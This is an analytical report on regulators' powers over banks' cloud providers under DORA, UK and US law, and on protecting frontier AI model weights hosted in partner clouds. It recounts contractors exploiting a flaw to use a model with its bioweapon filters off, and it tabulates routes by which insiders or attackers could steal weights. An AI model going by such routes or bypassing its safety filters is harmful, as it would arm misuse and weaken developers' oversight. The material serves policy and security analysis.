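On 1 April, the Lead Overseer issues a decision demanding the same reports. The provider can appeal to the agencies' Board of Appeal and ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision, but it sends a two-page summary instead. The Lead Overseer hears its reasons for withholding the rest and, on 11 May, imposes the full penalty of €1 million a day. The provider complies after 40 days and owes €40 million, which goes into the EU budget.

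The reports support the suspicion. The joint examination team inspects the provider's European operations centre and finishes on 31 July. The Lead Overseer then has three months to adopt its recommendations. During that time, it shows the provider a draft, because the provider must have 30 days to present evidence of any effect on customers not covered by DORA. On 31 October, it recommends that the provider restrict its engineers' access within six months.

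The provider now has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't. It refuses, arguing that tighter access would slow repairs for the hospital and everyone else. This refusal carries no daily penalty, even though it leaves the weakness in place and the earlier refusal only delayed some documents. A provider that accepted the recommendation but then withheld its progress reports could face a penalty again.

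If the Lead Overseer finds the explanation inadequate, it must publish the provider's name and the nature of the refusal, unless publication would cause disproportionate damage or endanger financial markets. For a company that sells security to banks, publication may be worse than the €40 million. But the provider could try to use the exception here, because announcing that its engineers have excessive access would also attract attackers. The Lead Overseer could reduce that risk by describing the problem only in general terms.

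From this point, pressure on the provider comes through the banks. Their supervisors tell them about the risks behind the recommendation, and the banks must take these into account. If the Polish bank does nothing, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow within 60 days unless its contracts address the risk. As a last resort, the supervisor can then require the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the provider removes the risk, or to end the contract.

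By then a year has passed since the first request, and the heaviest measure, suspending use of the service, falls on the bank. The supervisor must consider whether a suspension would endanger the bank's operations and give the bank time to adjust. The provider knows that if the service holds the bank's core accounts, a suspension could cause the kind of disruption that DORA exists to prevent.

The threat is more credible for a service that banks can replace. A supervisor might stop a bank from moving more data to the cloud, or from using one analytics tool, without shutting down the bank's payment system. If supervisors in several countries did this together, the provider would lose business across Europe. However, each supervisor decides for its own banks, and the Lead Overseer can encourage supervisors to act alike only through opinions that are neither binding nor public.

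### Can the Lead Overseer have a cloud attacked?

The Lead Overseer probably cannot run a TLPT on a provider or order one. Article 35 does not give it the power to test, and Articles 26 and 27 place the duty to undergo TLPTs on financial firms. The European Supervisory Authorities describe their requests, investigations and inspections at length in their guide, but do not mention TLPTs.

A court would probably expect a clearer legal basis than Article 39 before it let officials attack a cloud that a hospital was using. The article allows "all necessary" inspections, on site or off site, and they must cover the full range of systems, networks and devices that serve financial firms. A supporter of stronger oversight could argue that attacking a system is one way to inspect it. But the article specifies that inspectors may enter premises and seal premises, books or records, and it does not mention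 exploiting a flaw or deceiving an employee. The Lead Overseer must also try to minimise disruption to customers outside DORA.

The case for a recommendation is much stronger. The Lead Overseer can issue recommendations on any area it assesses under Article 33, including "the testing of ICT systems, infrastructure and controls". It could recommend that a provider hire outside testers for a threat-led test, or agree to a pooled test when banks propose one. The provider could refuse, but it would have to give its reasons within 60 days and might see its refusal published.

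This would partly fill a gap in the rules on pooled tests, which let a provider decline without giving reasons. The Lead Overseer could also recommend a scope, such as including the key-management system. Before any recommendation was issued, the provider would have 30 days to argue that the test would endanger other customers. That is the providers' best objection, and the Lead Overseer would be better informed than most banks in answering it, because it could demand the provider's records of past tests.

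**Test results.** The Lead Overseer can obtain the results of a critical provider's own testing. The European Commission's regulation covers any available independent testing of the provider's resilience, including "any type of threat led penetration testing" the provider has carried out. The European Supervisory Authorities also give security testing reports as an example of what they may collect periodically. Banks' supervisors can now see some of these results, but the banks are told only about the risks behind any recommendation.

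The rules are less direct about tests that banks carry out. In a pooled test, the provider hires the testers, so the Lead Overseer could treat the test as the provider's own. The provider might object that a bank directed it, but this would probably fail, because the regulation gives only examples and Article 37 lets the Lead Overseer require all information necessary for its duties. In the three-bank example, the provider holds the findings on its engineers' access and would have to hand them over.

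The Lead Overseer could also learn about the findings from the authorities. Article 48 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, requires supervisors and the Lead Overseer to exchange the information about critical providers that they need for their duties. The ECB supervises the Spanish bank and follows its test, so it should pass on a serious finding about the provider. It would have no reason to pass on the Polish bank's careless permissions, which concern only that bank. If one authority supervises a bank and another follows its TLPT, a finding may have to pass between them before it reaches the Lead Overseer.

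Inspection findings could also usefully inform pooled tests. If an inspection uncovered a weakness in the provider's identity system, the supervisors would receive the resulting recommendation. A TLPT authority that learned of it could insist that the next pooled test include that system and check the repair. Neither DORA nor the guide sets out a procedure for this.

The two regimes could also conflict. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual plan, supervisors may take measures "concerning" a critical provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. A TLPT authority can probably approve a bank's test plan without that agreement, because it is dealing with the bank, but a supervisor that directly required the provider to admit testers might need it.

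### The first year of oversight

The first 19 providers have been under oversight since December 2025 at the latest, because oversight begins within a month of designation. Little has been published about what the examination teams have done since then. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, a legal briefing written a little over a year after DORA began to apply, cites the teams' deployment as one sign that the regime is now in operation. It also reports that oversight is changing how financial firms and providers negotiate audit rights, subcontracting and exit plans. Much of this negotiation began when firms compiled their registers and found gaps in their contracts.

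Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward* reviews the annual reports that the EU's financial supervisors published between March and July 2026. It finds a general shift from writing rules to checking whether firms follow them, but notes that parts of DORA still need further rules and staff. The annual reports cover 2025, and the agencies designated the providers only six weeks before the year ended, so the reports are better evidence of how the agencies prepared for oversight than of how well it works.

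The agencies do not appear to have published any finding or recommendation about a named provider. Their recommendations are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that they have found nothing. Outsiders would normally hear of a case only if the Lead Overseer imposed a penalty or published a provider's refusal, and it can withhold either announcement if publication would do too much harm.

It is also early to expect a public refusal. If a team had finished an inspection at the end of June 2026, the Lead Overseer would have had until the end of September to adopt its recommendations, and the provider could have waited until late November to reply. The lack of one so far could mean that providers are cooperating, that examinations are slow, or that a dispute has not yet become public.

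The agencies will have an opportunity to disclose more at *The first two years of DORA Oversight*, an event the European Banking Authority plans to hold in November 2026. The two years must include preparations, since direct oversight of the providers will be less than a year old by then. Without naming providers, the agencies could report how many inspections they had completed, how many recommendations providers had rejected, and whether any recommendation concerned testing.

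The European Supervisory Authorities' published work in 2026 has concentrated on financial firms. Their June report on incidents counted failures at third parties but did not examine the providers. About a third of the major incidents affected more than one country, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. This supports the case for overseeing shared providers at EU level.

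On 31 July, the agencies issued a statement on the ICT risks of frontier AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the agencies expect financial firms to get better at preventing and detecting attacks, and that the statement creates no new legal duties for technology providers. The statement may still affect an AI company through its contracts with banks, including any clause on cooperating in TLPTs.

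### Systems and staff outside the EU

The Lead Overseer can inspect a provider's offices in Dublin or Luxembourg without its consent, but the hyperscalers have their headquarters in the United States, where many of the people who design and defend their identity and key-management systems may also work. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

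Article 36 of DORA allows an inspection outside the EU only if the Lead Overseer cannot achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or premises. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The provider must consent, and the Lead Overseer must notify the foreign authority, which must not object. A provider can therefore refuse an inspection outside the EU without the daily penalty it would face for refusing one inside the EU.

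If the provider consents, the inspectors have fewer powers than in the EU. They can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. But Article 36 does not let them summon the provider's representatives, request records of telephone and data traffic, or seal premises or documents. For example, an engineer in Seattle who had approved a colleague's excessive access could decline an interview, and the inspectors could not summon anyone else instead.

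The Lead Overseer has a better chance of obtaining documents. It can send a binding request to the provider's European company for information about data centres and services outside the EU. The European Supervisory Authorities expect that company to have the authority and technical means to retrieve the information, to make the right staff available, and to have managers senior enough to make commitments on the provider's behalf. The guide that sets out these expectations has no legal force, but a provider that failed to produce the documents could face a penalty for breaching the request.

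This would work reasonably well for documents that an employee in Seattle can send to Dublin, such as a list of signing keys or a red-team report, but less well if the overseers suspected that the documents were incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not explain the theft of the signing key, even with Microsoft's full cooperation. A Lead Overseer that received only what the provider chose to send would probably learn less.

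If the Lead Overseer cannot carry out its work abroad, it must rely on the facts and documents it has. It must also record what it could not examine and take the consequences into account in its recommendations. For instance, it could recommend that the provider commission an independent test of a system its inspectors could not examine. The provider could reject that recommendation too, but it would have to explain why.

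DORA requires the European Supervisory Authorities to make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities so that inspections abroad can run smoothly. In January 2026, they signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK's financial regulators. DORA requires such an arrangement to include procedures for coordinating oversight and passing on information. The foreign authority must also promptly report when it believes a critical provider has broken the authority's rules, and it can send a representative to join an inspection if needed.

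Even with the memorandum, EU inspectors need the provider's consent and no objection from the UK authority for each inspection in the UK. Article 36 of DORA sets these conditions. Under DORA, cooperation arrangements cannot remove them and create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states. The memorandum may make the second condition easier to meet, because the regulators can settle in advance how to handle a request.

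The memorandum may be most useful for sharing information. If UK regulators found a weakness in a cloud that also serves EU banks, they could warn the Lead Overseer without sending staff across a border. The Lead Overseer could then use its powers against the provider's European company. The memorandum does not extend to the United States.

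## British and American powers over banks' technology providers

British regulators can order a provider to repair a weakness, at least where it affects services that much of the country's financial system relies on, whereas the EU's Lead Overseer can only recommend a repair. American bank regulators have had the power to examine outside companies that do work for banks since 1962. Neither the British nor the American power explicitly covers covert test attacks on a cloud provider, so regulators who wanted such a test would have to rely on more general wording.

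### Nine critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies become "critical third parties". Three regulators then oversee them jointly: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

The Treasury can designate a company only if it believes that a failure of the company's services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. It must consider how many and what kinds of firms use those services, and how much essential activities depend on them. The regulators usually recommend candidates, according to the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), but the Treasury can act without a recommendation.

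The regime took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no companies until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury designated the first four. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* lists them as the European companies of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to remain small.

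None of the nine mainly develops AI models. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might later need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Oversight covers only a company's "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system. It applies wherever the company carries them out, so a British bank's cloud is not exempt just because its identity system runs in America.

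### The tests a provider must run

A critical third party must run two kinds of test itself. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a supervisory statement that all three regulators issued, explains what they expect.

In a scenario test, the provider checks whether it could keep a systemic service running through a severe but plausible disruption. It first decides how long a disruption to the service would be tolerable. The scenarios should regularly include events such as the loss of an important supplier, a power failure, and damage to data by ransomware or a malicious insider. The provider chooses the scenarios but should show them to the regulators and its customers beforehand and add any the regulators request. It should run these tests at least once a year.

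Suppose a cloud provider sets a four-hour limit for restoring its key-management service. It assumes that an insider has wrecked part of the system at a busy time, and finds that it can restore the service in three hours. When it also assumes that the backup site is out of action, recovery takes seven hours, so the provider would exceed its limit if both happened together.

This test starts roughly where a TLPT would end, because the regulators want the provider to assume that the disruption has already occurred rather than concentrate on preventing it. The provider would therefore not learn how an outsider might take over an engineer's account, or whether its defenders would notice.

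A provider could also do well in such a test while remaining vulnerable to data theft that doesn't interrupt its service. Storm-0558 read its victims' mail for weeks while Exchange Online kept running, so a limit measured in hours of disruption would not have captured the damage. The regulators require at least one time-based measure and let the provider choose whether to add others, such as the number of records stolen.

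In the second kind of test, the provider simulates an incident with a representative sample of the financial firms it serves and follows its "playbook", its written plans for handling one. Firms don't have to take part, though the regulators tell them it is in their interest. Those that do can judge whether the provider's warnings are clear and prompt, and suggest improvements. The provider must hold the exercise at least every two years and should not choose the easiest format each time.

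The four companies designated in July 2026 are due to complete their first scenario tests and first exercise by July 2027. Each also had to send the regulators an interim self-assessment within three months of designation, by 13 October 2026.

### What customers learn

The UK rules entitle customers to more information than the EU's oversight rules, under which banks learn only about the risks behind a recommendation. A critical third party must give the firms that use its systemic services the results of its mandatory tests and exercises, and tell them about any action it has taken in response. It must also give them its annual self-assessment and the limit it has set for disruption to each service. It can remove passages meant only for the regulators, and it does not have to share the interim self-assessment.

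In the key-management example, the bank would learn that recovery might take seven hours and could plan for an outage that long. The provider would also have to tell the bank what it was doing about the slow recovery. But the provider designs the test and writes up the results, so the bank still depends on the provider's account, as it does when the provider uses its own red team. The regulators can ask for the underlying evidence, which gives the provider a reason to be accurate.

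The regulators can also request the results of tests that their rules don't require, such as a red-team exercise. They expect providers to remove contract terms that would prevent them from sharing these results, including terms in agreements for industry-wide tests. If a hyperscaler joined a pooled test under DORA, British regulators could therefore ask it for the findings, with the EU authorities' consent where the law requires it.

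A provider cannot rely on audit certificates alone, because the Bank of England warns that they will not always give the regulators enough assurance.

Customers would hear about some security failures but not others. A provider must report an incident to the affected firms if it may have seriously harmed the confidentiality of their data, even if the service never stopped. An intrusion like Storm-0558's into a systemic service would probably have to be reported, but the Entra ID flaw probably would not, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused it. The regulators treat events with no actual impact as near misses, which providers should report only in aggregate in their self-assessments. A bank might read that its provider had 12 near misses in a year without learning that one of them could have given an attacker access to almost every tenant.

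### Can British regulators order a TLPT?

British regulators use threat-led tests on financial firms through a programme called CBEST. Their July 2022 discussion paper on critical third parties, DP3/22, raised threat-led testing as one way to check those third parties too.

By December 2023, when they consulted on draft rules, they planned to use other methods. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) summarises the main proposals on testing and evidence: self-assessments, scenario tests, a yearly playbook exercise with customers, and reviews by outside experts. The final rules of November 2024 kept this approach but made the playbook exercise less frequent. The rules require regular testing of a provider's cyber defences, but do not require every provider to undergo a TLPT.

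The regulators received 62 responses to their draft. Technology providers wanted them to rely as much as possible on existing certificates and the providers' own tests, while financial firms wanted more accountability and more information. The result on threat-led testing is closer to what the providers wanted, but their lobbying may not have caused this, because the regulators had also gained a power they could hold in reserve.

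Section 312N of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament added in 2023, lets the regulators direct a critical third party in writing to do, or refrain from doing, anything they specify. They can take disciplinary action against a provider that disobeys. The power seems to cover a direction to hire outside testers, give them an engineer's account and let them look for a dummy encryption key. The regulators already plan to use it to order earlier or more frequent playbook exercises, so they clearly think it extends to testing.

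A provider could make two arguments against a direction, though neither seems strong enough to rule one out. The first is that Parliament would not have left something as dangerous as an attack on a live public cloud to such general wording. The second is that the regulators wrote detailed rules on testing and chose not to include TLPTs, but they may have left out a routine duty because they preferred to order tests case by case. A provider would have a better reason to challenge a particular direction if the test could endanger a hospital on the same cloud, especially if the direction set no limits on the testers.

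The regulators could therefore probably order a TLPT, though this is an inference from the wording of the power, and no court appears to have considered the question. Such an order would not need the provider's consent, which DORA requires for a pooled test.

The order might still not cover every system that matters. The regulators can demand information from other companies in a provider's group, but their power of direction applies to the company the Treasury designated. If they directed Microsoft's Irish company to allow an attack on an identity system that its American parent controls, the Irish company would need the parent's cooperation. The rules partly address this by requiring a designated company to take reasonable steps to ensure that group companies in its supply chain help it meet its duties, so the Irish company would be in a difficult position if its parent refused outright.

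The second group of designations creates a similar problem with suppliers outside the group. Form3 runs its payment service across several providers' clouds at once. Like Murex, it could let testers attack its own software but not the clouds it runs on. If those clouds belonged to designated companies, the regulators could also direct those companies, which no single customer could do.

The regulators could also order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, who could read a provider's red-team reports and check whether it had fixed the weaknesses. This would be easier to arrange than a TLPT and safer for other customers, but the expert would be reviewing attacks that the provider had designed. Customers should receive a summary of the main findings.

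### The US Bank Service Company Act

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal regulator regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, to the same extent as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. The regulator doesn't need a list of critical companies to do this. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

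The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. Regulators treat outsourced data processing as covered, though a cloud provider could argue that it merely rents out computers on which the bank does its own bookkeeping. Regulators have long examined data-processing companies, and the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation often examine the largest ones together.

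In the best-known examination of a hyperscaler, the Federal Reserve examined an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019. The Wall Street Journal revealed it that August. The examination shows that regulators will use their powers on a company like Amazon, but not how closely they looked at the systems Amazon itself runs. Regulators don't normally publish such examinations, so a lack of news about later ones is weak evidence that none took place.

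Banks learn little more than the public unless they request the examination report. Under guidance from the OCC, which supervises national banks, a bank can request a report through its regulator only if it already had a contract with the provider when the examination took place, and it must keep the report confidential. A bank choosing between Amazon and Google therefore cannot compare their reports before it signs, when a bad finding would be most useful. Examiners also share some of their comments only with regulators.

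The secrecy may make a provider more open with examiners, since it knows they won't reveal its weaknesses to thousands of customers. But banks remain responsible for the provider's risks, even though their own regulator may know much more about the provider than they do.

It is less clear in the US than in the UK whether a regulator could order a TLPT of a cloud provider. The Act subjects the provider's work to regulation "to the same extent" as the bank's own, so a regulator could argue that it may require the provider to undergo any test it may require of a bank. It can also issue orders to carry out the Act. However, the federal bank regulators expect banks to run penetration tests but impose no general duty to undergo anything like a TLPT. A regulator that wanted to test Amazon's virtualisation layer this way would therefore have almost no established practice to follow.

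### Who can insist on an attack

The EU, British and American systems compare as follows. The British and American entries on who would learn the result describe what would probably happen if regulators ordered an attack.

| | Who can make a provider accept an attack on its live systems? | Who would learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The bank, through its contract, for an individual TLPT; nobody for a pooled test | The provider, the tested banks and their TLPT authorities; the Lead Overseer if it asks |
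| UK | Probably the three regulators, by direction | The provider and the regulators; customers should get at least the main findings |
| US | Nobody clearly | The provider and the regulators; existing customers on request, if the findings go into an examination report |

The British entry on customers is uncertain because the duty to share results covers tests that a provider performs to comply with the regulators' rules, and a provider might argue that a test under a one-off direction falls outside those rules. But the provider must also give customers enough timely information to manage the risks of using its services, so it would struggle to use that argument to justify not telling them about a serious weakness in its key-management system.

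A British order could also help banks elsewhere, because a hyperscaler may run the same systems for customers in many countries. If testers in a British exercise reached a dummy key, a British bank might receive the main findings directly from the provider. A Spanish bank relying on the same key-management system would probably have to wait for the British regulators to tell the Lead Overseer and for its own supervisor to explain the risk.

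## Frontier model weights in partner clouds

The cloud companies that hold European banks' data also run frontier AI models, the most advanced models available. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, a family of models from the American developer Anthropic. Microsoft also sells access to models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. To run a model, a cloud company needs a copy of the model's weights on its machines.

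If a thief steals a login, the developer can end their access to the model by closing the account. But a thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere for as long as they like, and can retrain it to answer requests that the developer had trained it to refuse.

Anthropic has already had a case of the first kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors had taken no weights, so closing the route ended their access.

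### Where the copies are

A developer needs a model's weights on the machines that train it and on the machines that run it for the developer's own customers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent many of these machines from cloud companies, which makes them tenants, much like a bank that uses the cloud. A cloud company that sells the model as part of its own service may run more copies in accounts that the developer doesn't control.

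Developers publish little about exactly where their model weights are stored. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from the regions where Amazon and Google offered Claude that the weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. He expected them to be in many of Microsoft's soon, since Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude. The lists of regions suggest that the weights are widely spread, but they don't give an exact count, because a cloud can accept a request in one region and pass it to a model running in another.

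### Amazon Bedrock's deployment accounts

Amazon sells other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in what it calls a Model Deployment Account. Each developer has one such account in every region where AWS offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developer cannot access them.

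AWS mentions only software for running and training the model, but that software could not produce any output without the weights. Poolside, another developer that sells through Bedrock, writes that its models are stored encrypted in a deployment account. It is therefore safe to assume that the weights are there too.

Suppose a bank uses a model on Bedrock to summarise loan applications. The bank's software sends a loan application to Bedrock, the copy of the model in the deployment account writes the summary, and Bedrock returns it. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, this traffic stays within the AWS network. The bank can use the model but cannot access the account that holds it.

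The arrangement protects the bank's data from the developer, which cannot enter the account and so cannot read Bedrock's logs or the bank's questions and answers. Some models, however, are available only to customers who let AWS keep such data and share it with the developer. Even then, the shared data would not give the developer access to the account or show who had opened the weights.

Hosting weights in a partner's cloud makes theft harder for the developer to notice. The US State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion through a log of its own mail, but a developer has no equivalent log for the copy of its model on Bedrock. It would depend on AWS to spot an intruder and report the theft. A private contract could require AWS to send prompt alerts, but only for thefts that AWS's monitoring detected.

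It also gives the developer less power to authorise a test than a bank has. A bank can test its own tenant, but the deployment account belongs to AWS. Neither the developer nor the bank can permit testers to attack any part of that account, even the upper layers that a customer would normally control.

The separate account also improves security by stopping a break-in at the developer from spreading to AWS. A thief who tricked one of the developer's engineers into revealing a password could not use it to open the copy on Bedrock, though it might open the original in the developer's own tenant. However, the extra copy gives thieves another place to attack.

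These details apply to Bedrock. Google and Microsoft may divide control differently, so a developer that sells through all three clouds may need three different agreements on who can inspect, monitor and test its weights.

### Who could reach the weights

The people who could reach a copy depend on where it is. An administrator at the developer may have access to the copy in its rented tenant but not to the one on Bedrock, while the provider's staff run systems beneath both. The main routes are:

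| Who | How they might get the weights | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's administrators, or someone using their accounts | Copy the weights from the developer's own tenant | Approval by a second person; limits on outgoing data |
| Another customer of the cloud | Exploit a flaw in the separation between tenants | The provider's checks on identity and permissions |
| The provider's staff, or someone using their accounts | Use administration tools or change the software that runs the model | The provider's access rules; confidential computing |
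| Someone who controls the firmware, the software built into hardware | Tamper with a machine before its operating system starts | Checks that the firmware is genuine |
| Someone inside the data centre | Take a disk or connect equipment to a running machine | Encryption; guards, cameras and physical barriers |

The second row covers a kind of flaw that researchers have found in Microsoft's Entra ID and in several Google services, including one that runs AI models. A flaw in an identity or key-management system might expose a model and a bank's database at once.

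When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its measures included two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data. The second of these works because the weights are large. The time needed to copy them over a network is:

Copying time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in less than three hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives the defenders far longer to notice.

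The limit works only if the thief has to use that connection. A technician who carries away a disk bypasses the connection, and an administrator who controls the network might be able to raise the limit. On Bedrock, AWS operates the account, so AWS would have to apply the limit for the developer.

AWS also applies "zero operator access" to Bedrock, which is meant to keep its own staff away from customers' data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* uses the term for customers' questions and the model's answers, with exceptions specific to some models. Measures that keep staff out of a running machine would probably help protect the weights too, but the commitment is about customers' data, not the developer's.

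### What confidential computing protects

Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator who controls the machine might then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware protections meant to prevent this.

In outline, confidential computing uses the main processor to create a protected area that other software on the machine, including the provider's virtualisation layer, cannot read. An AI chip with the same feature extends the protection to its own calculations, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.

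Before the weights arrive, the hardware produces a signed record of the firmware and software it has started, a process called attestation. The signature depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip, so an administrator cannot simply write a false record. The developer's key server compares the record with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match. The machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

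If an engineer at the cloud provider changes the model's software to save a second copy of the weights, the software produces a different record, so the key server withholds the key. If the engineer instead starts the approved software and tries to read its memory from the host, the hardware blocks the attempt.

**Approved software.** Attestation confirms which program is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker copy files, the key server will still release the key. The developer has to find the flaw another way, such as through a code audit or a test attack.

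The protection also depends on who runs the key server. If the cloud provider both hosts the model and decides which software may receive the key, a thief who takes over its key-management system could approve a program that steals the weights. A developer could reduce this risk by running the key server itself, outside that cloud, but if the developer's server failed, the cloud could not start new copies of the model.

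**Physical access.** The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and firmware. Someone who can open the machine may also attack the hardware directly. Habryka argues that it is extremely difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access from extracting the contents of a machine's memory. Confidential computing makes extraction harder, but how much harder depends on the chip and the attacker's equipment.

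Keeping weights inside a protected area does not stop people from misusing a model without copying it. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview would have had the same access even if every weight had been inside such an area.

Anthropic has published a paper on running models with confidential computing. Habryka says most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres in 2025, and suspects that the data centres Anthropic used did not fully follow them either. The paper is weak evidence for that suspicion, because a company may recommend measures it has already introduced. But a developer's support for confidential computing does not show that its partners use it for every copy of the model's weights.

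### What Anthropic promises about partner clouds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to evaluate whether its security measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

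The threat model included criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It excluded states that specifically targeted the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that could develop attacks using unknown flaws. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who had access to systems that process the weights or could request such access.

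A separate clause on third-party environments required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. On paper, weak security at a partner could have stopped Anthropic from using that partner. But the clause required only documentation, and Anthropic did not have to publish it or send testers into the partner's systems.

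Version 3.0 replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the clause on third-party environments. The changes that matter most for partner clouds are these:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner clouds | Document how models meet the standard there | An Anthropic officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy |
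| Security standard | Protection against a list of attackers | Keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong; pursue further goals in a public roadmap |
| Outside checks | Plans for independent audits and red-team tests | Outside review of some risk reports; a yearly review of procedures |
| If security falls short | Restrict deployment and scaling | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

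Anthropic may still protect its partners' copies as well as before, since it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report updates. But outsiders have lost the only clause that explicitly required Anthropic to account for its partners' security. A contract is also harder to check against a policy that doesn't specify what the partner's cloud has to withstand.

Anthropic (2026) lists three later versions, the last from May 2026, and its summaries include no new promise about partner clouds. A change in April did strengthen outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

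Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. He was writing about decisions to release models, but the objection applies to hosting too, because the officer who reviews a contract with Amazon works for Anthropic, which wants to sell Claude through Amazon.

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the most dangerous models, those recommendations include security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the American research institute RAND that would withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise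 to reach SL4 on its own.

### The dispute over cloud insiders

Habryka published his argument in November 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force. He reasoned that the weights can be no safer than the clouds that hold them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams. With a senior executive's support, a team could alter access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing and extract the weights there. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

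He did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He also said that hosting Claude in these clouds was not especially reckless, and that his main concern was whether Anthropic's written promises meant anything.

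Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for clouds. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's help. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

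Anthropic's position was therefore that its security promise did not cover some of the people at its cloud providers whom Habryka worried about.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended this reading. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access to the weights, and pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses the word in a similarly broad way. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access, or that these companies employed people to steal from their partners. He said his main concern with models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

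Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached its definition of sophisticated insiders to the phrase "internal employees", which would not normally include a technician at Amazon. It also listed corporate espionage teams separately, without exempting teams at its partners.

The definition was also broader than Karnofsky's reading. It covered anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could include many data centre workers. Karnofsky had in mind only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and said he did not know why Anthropic had used the broader wording. On his reading, a technician who could open the machine but had no permission to see the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would still cover theft by that technician.

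Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends on whether such a technician could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed this would be quite difficult, but was not confident. Habryka thought people with physical access and an executive's help could probably manage it. Neither had published test results to settle the matter, and Anthropic could not easily describe its defences in public without helping attackers.

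An outside hacker who took over an engineer's account at a provider might also reach the same systems, without any executive's approval. Amazon has strong reasons not to steal from a partner in which it has invested billions, but those reasons would not stop a hacker or a bribed technician.

Version 3.0 drops the disputed footnote but does not settle who counts as an insider. For models that could automate large amounts of research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious employees and other insiders with the highest levels of access. It also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could trust the companies but still need protection from people who work there.

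### What outsiders have tested

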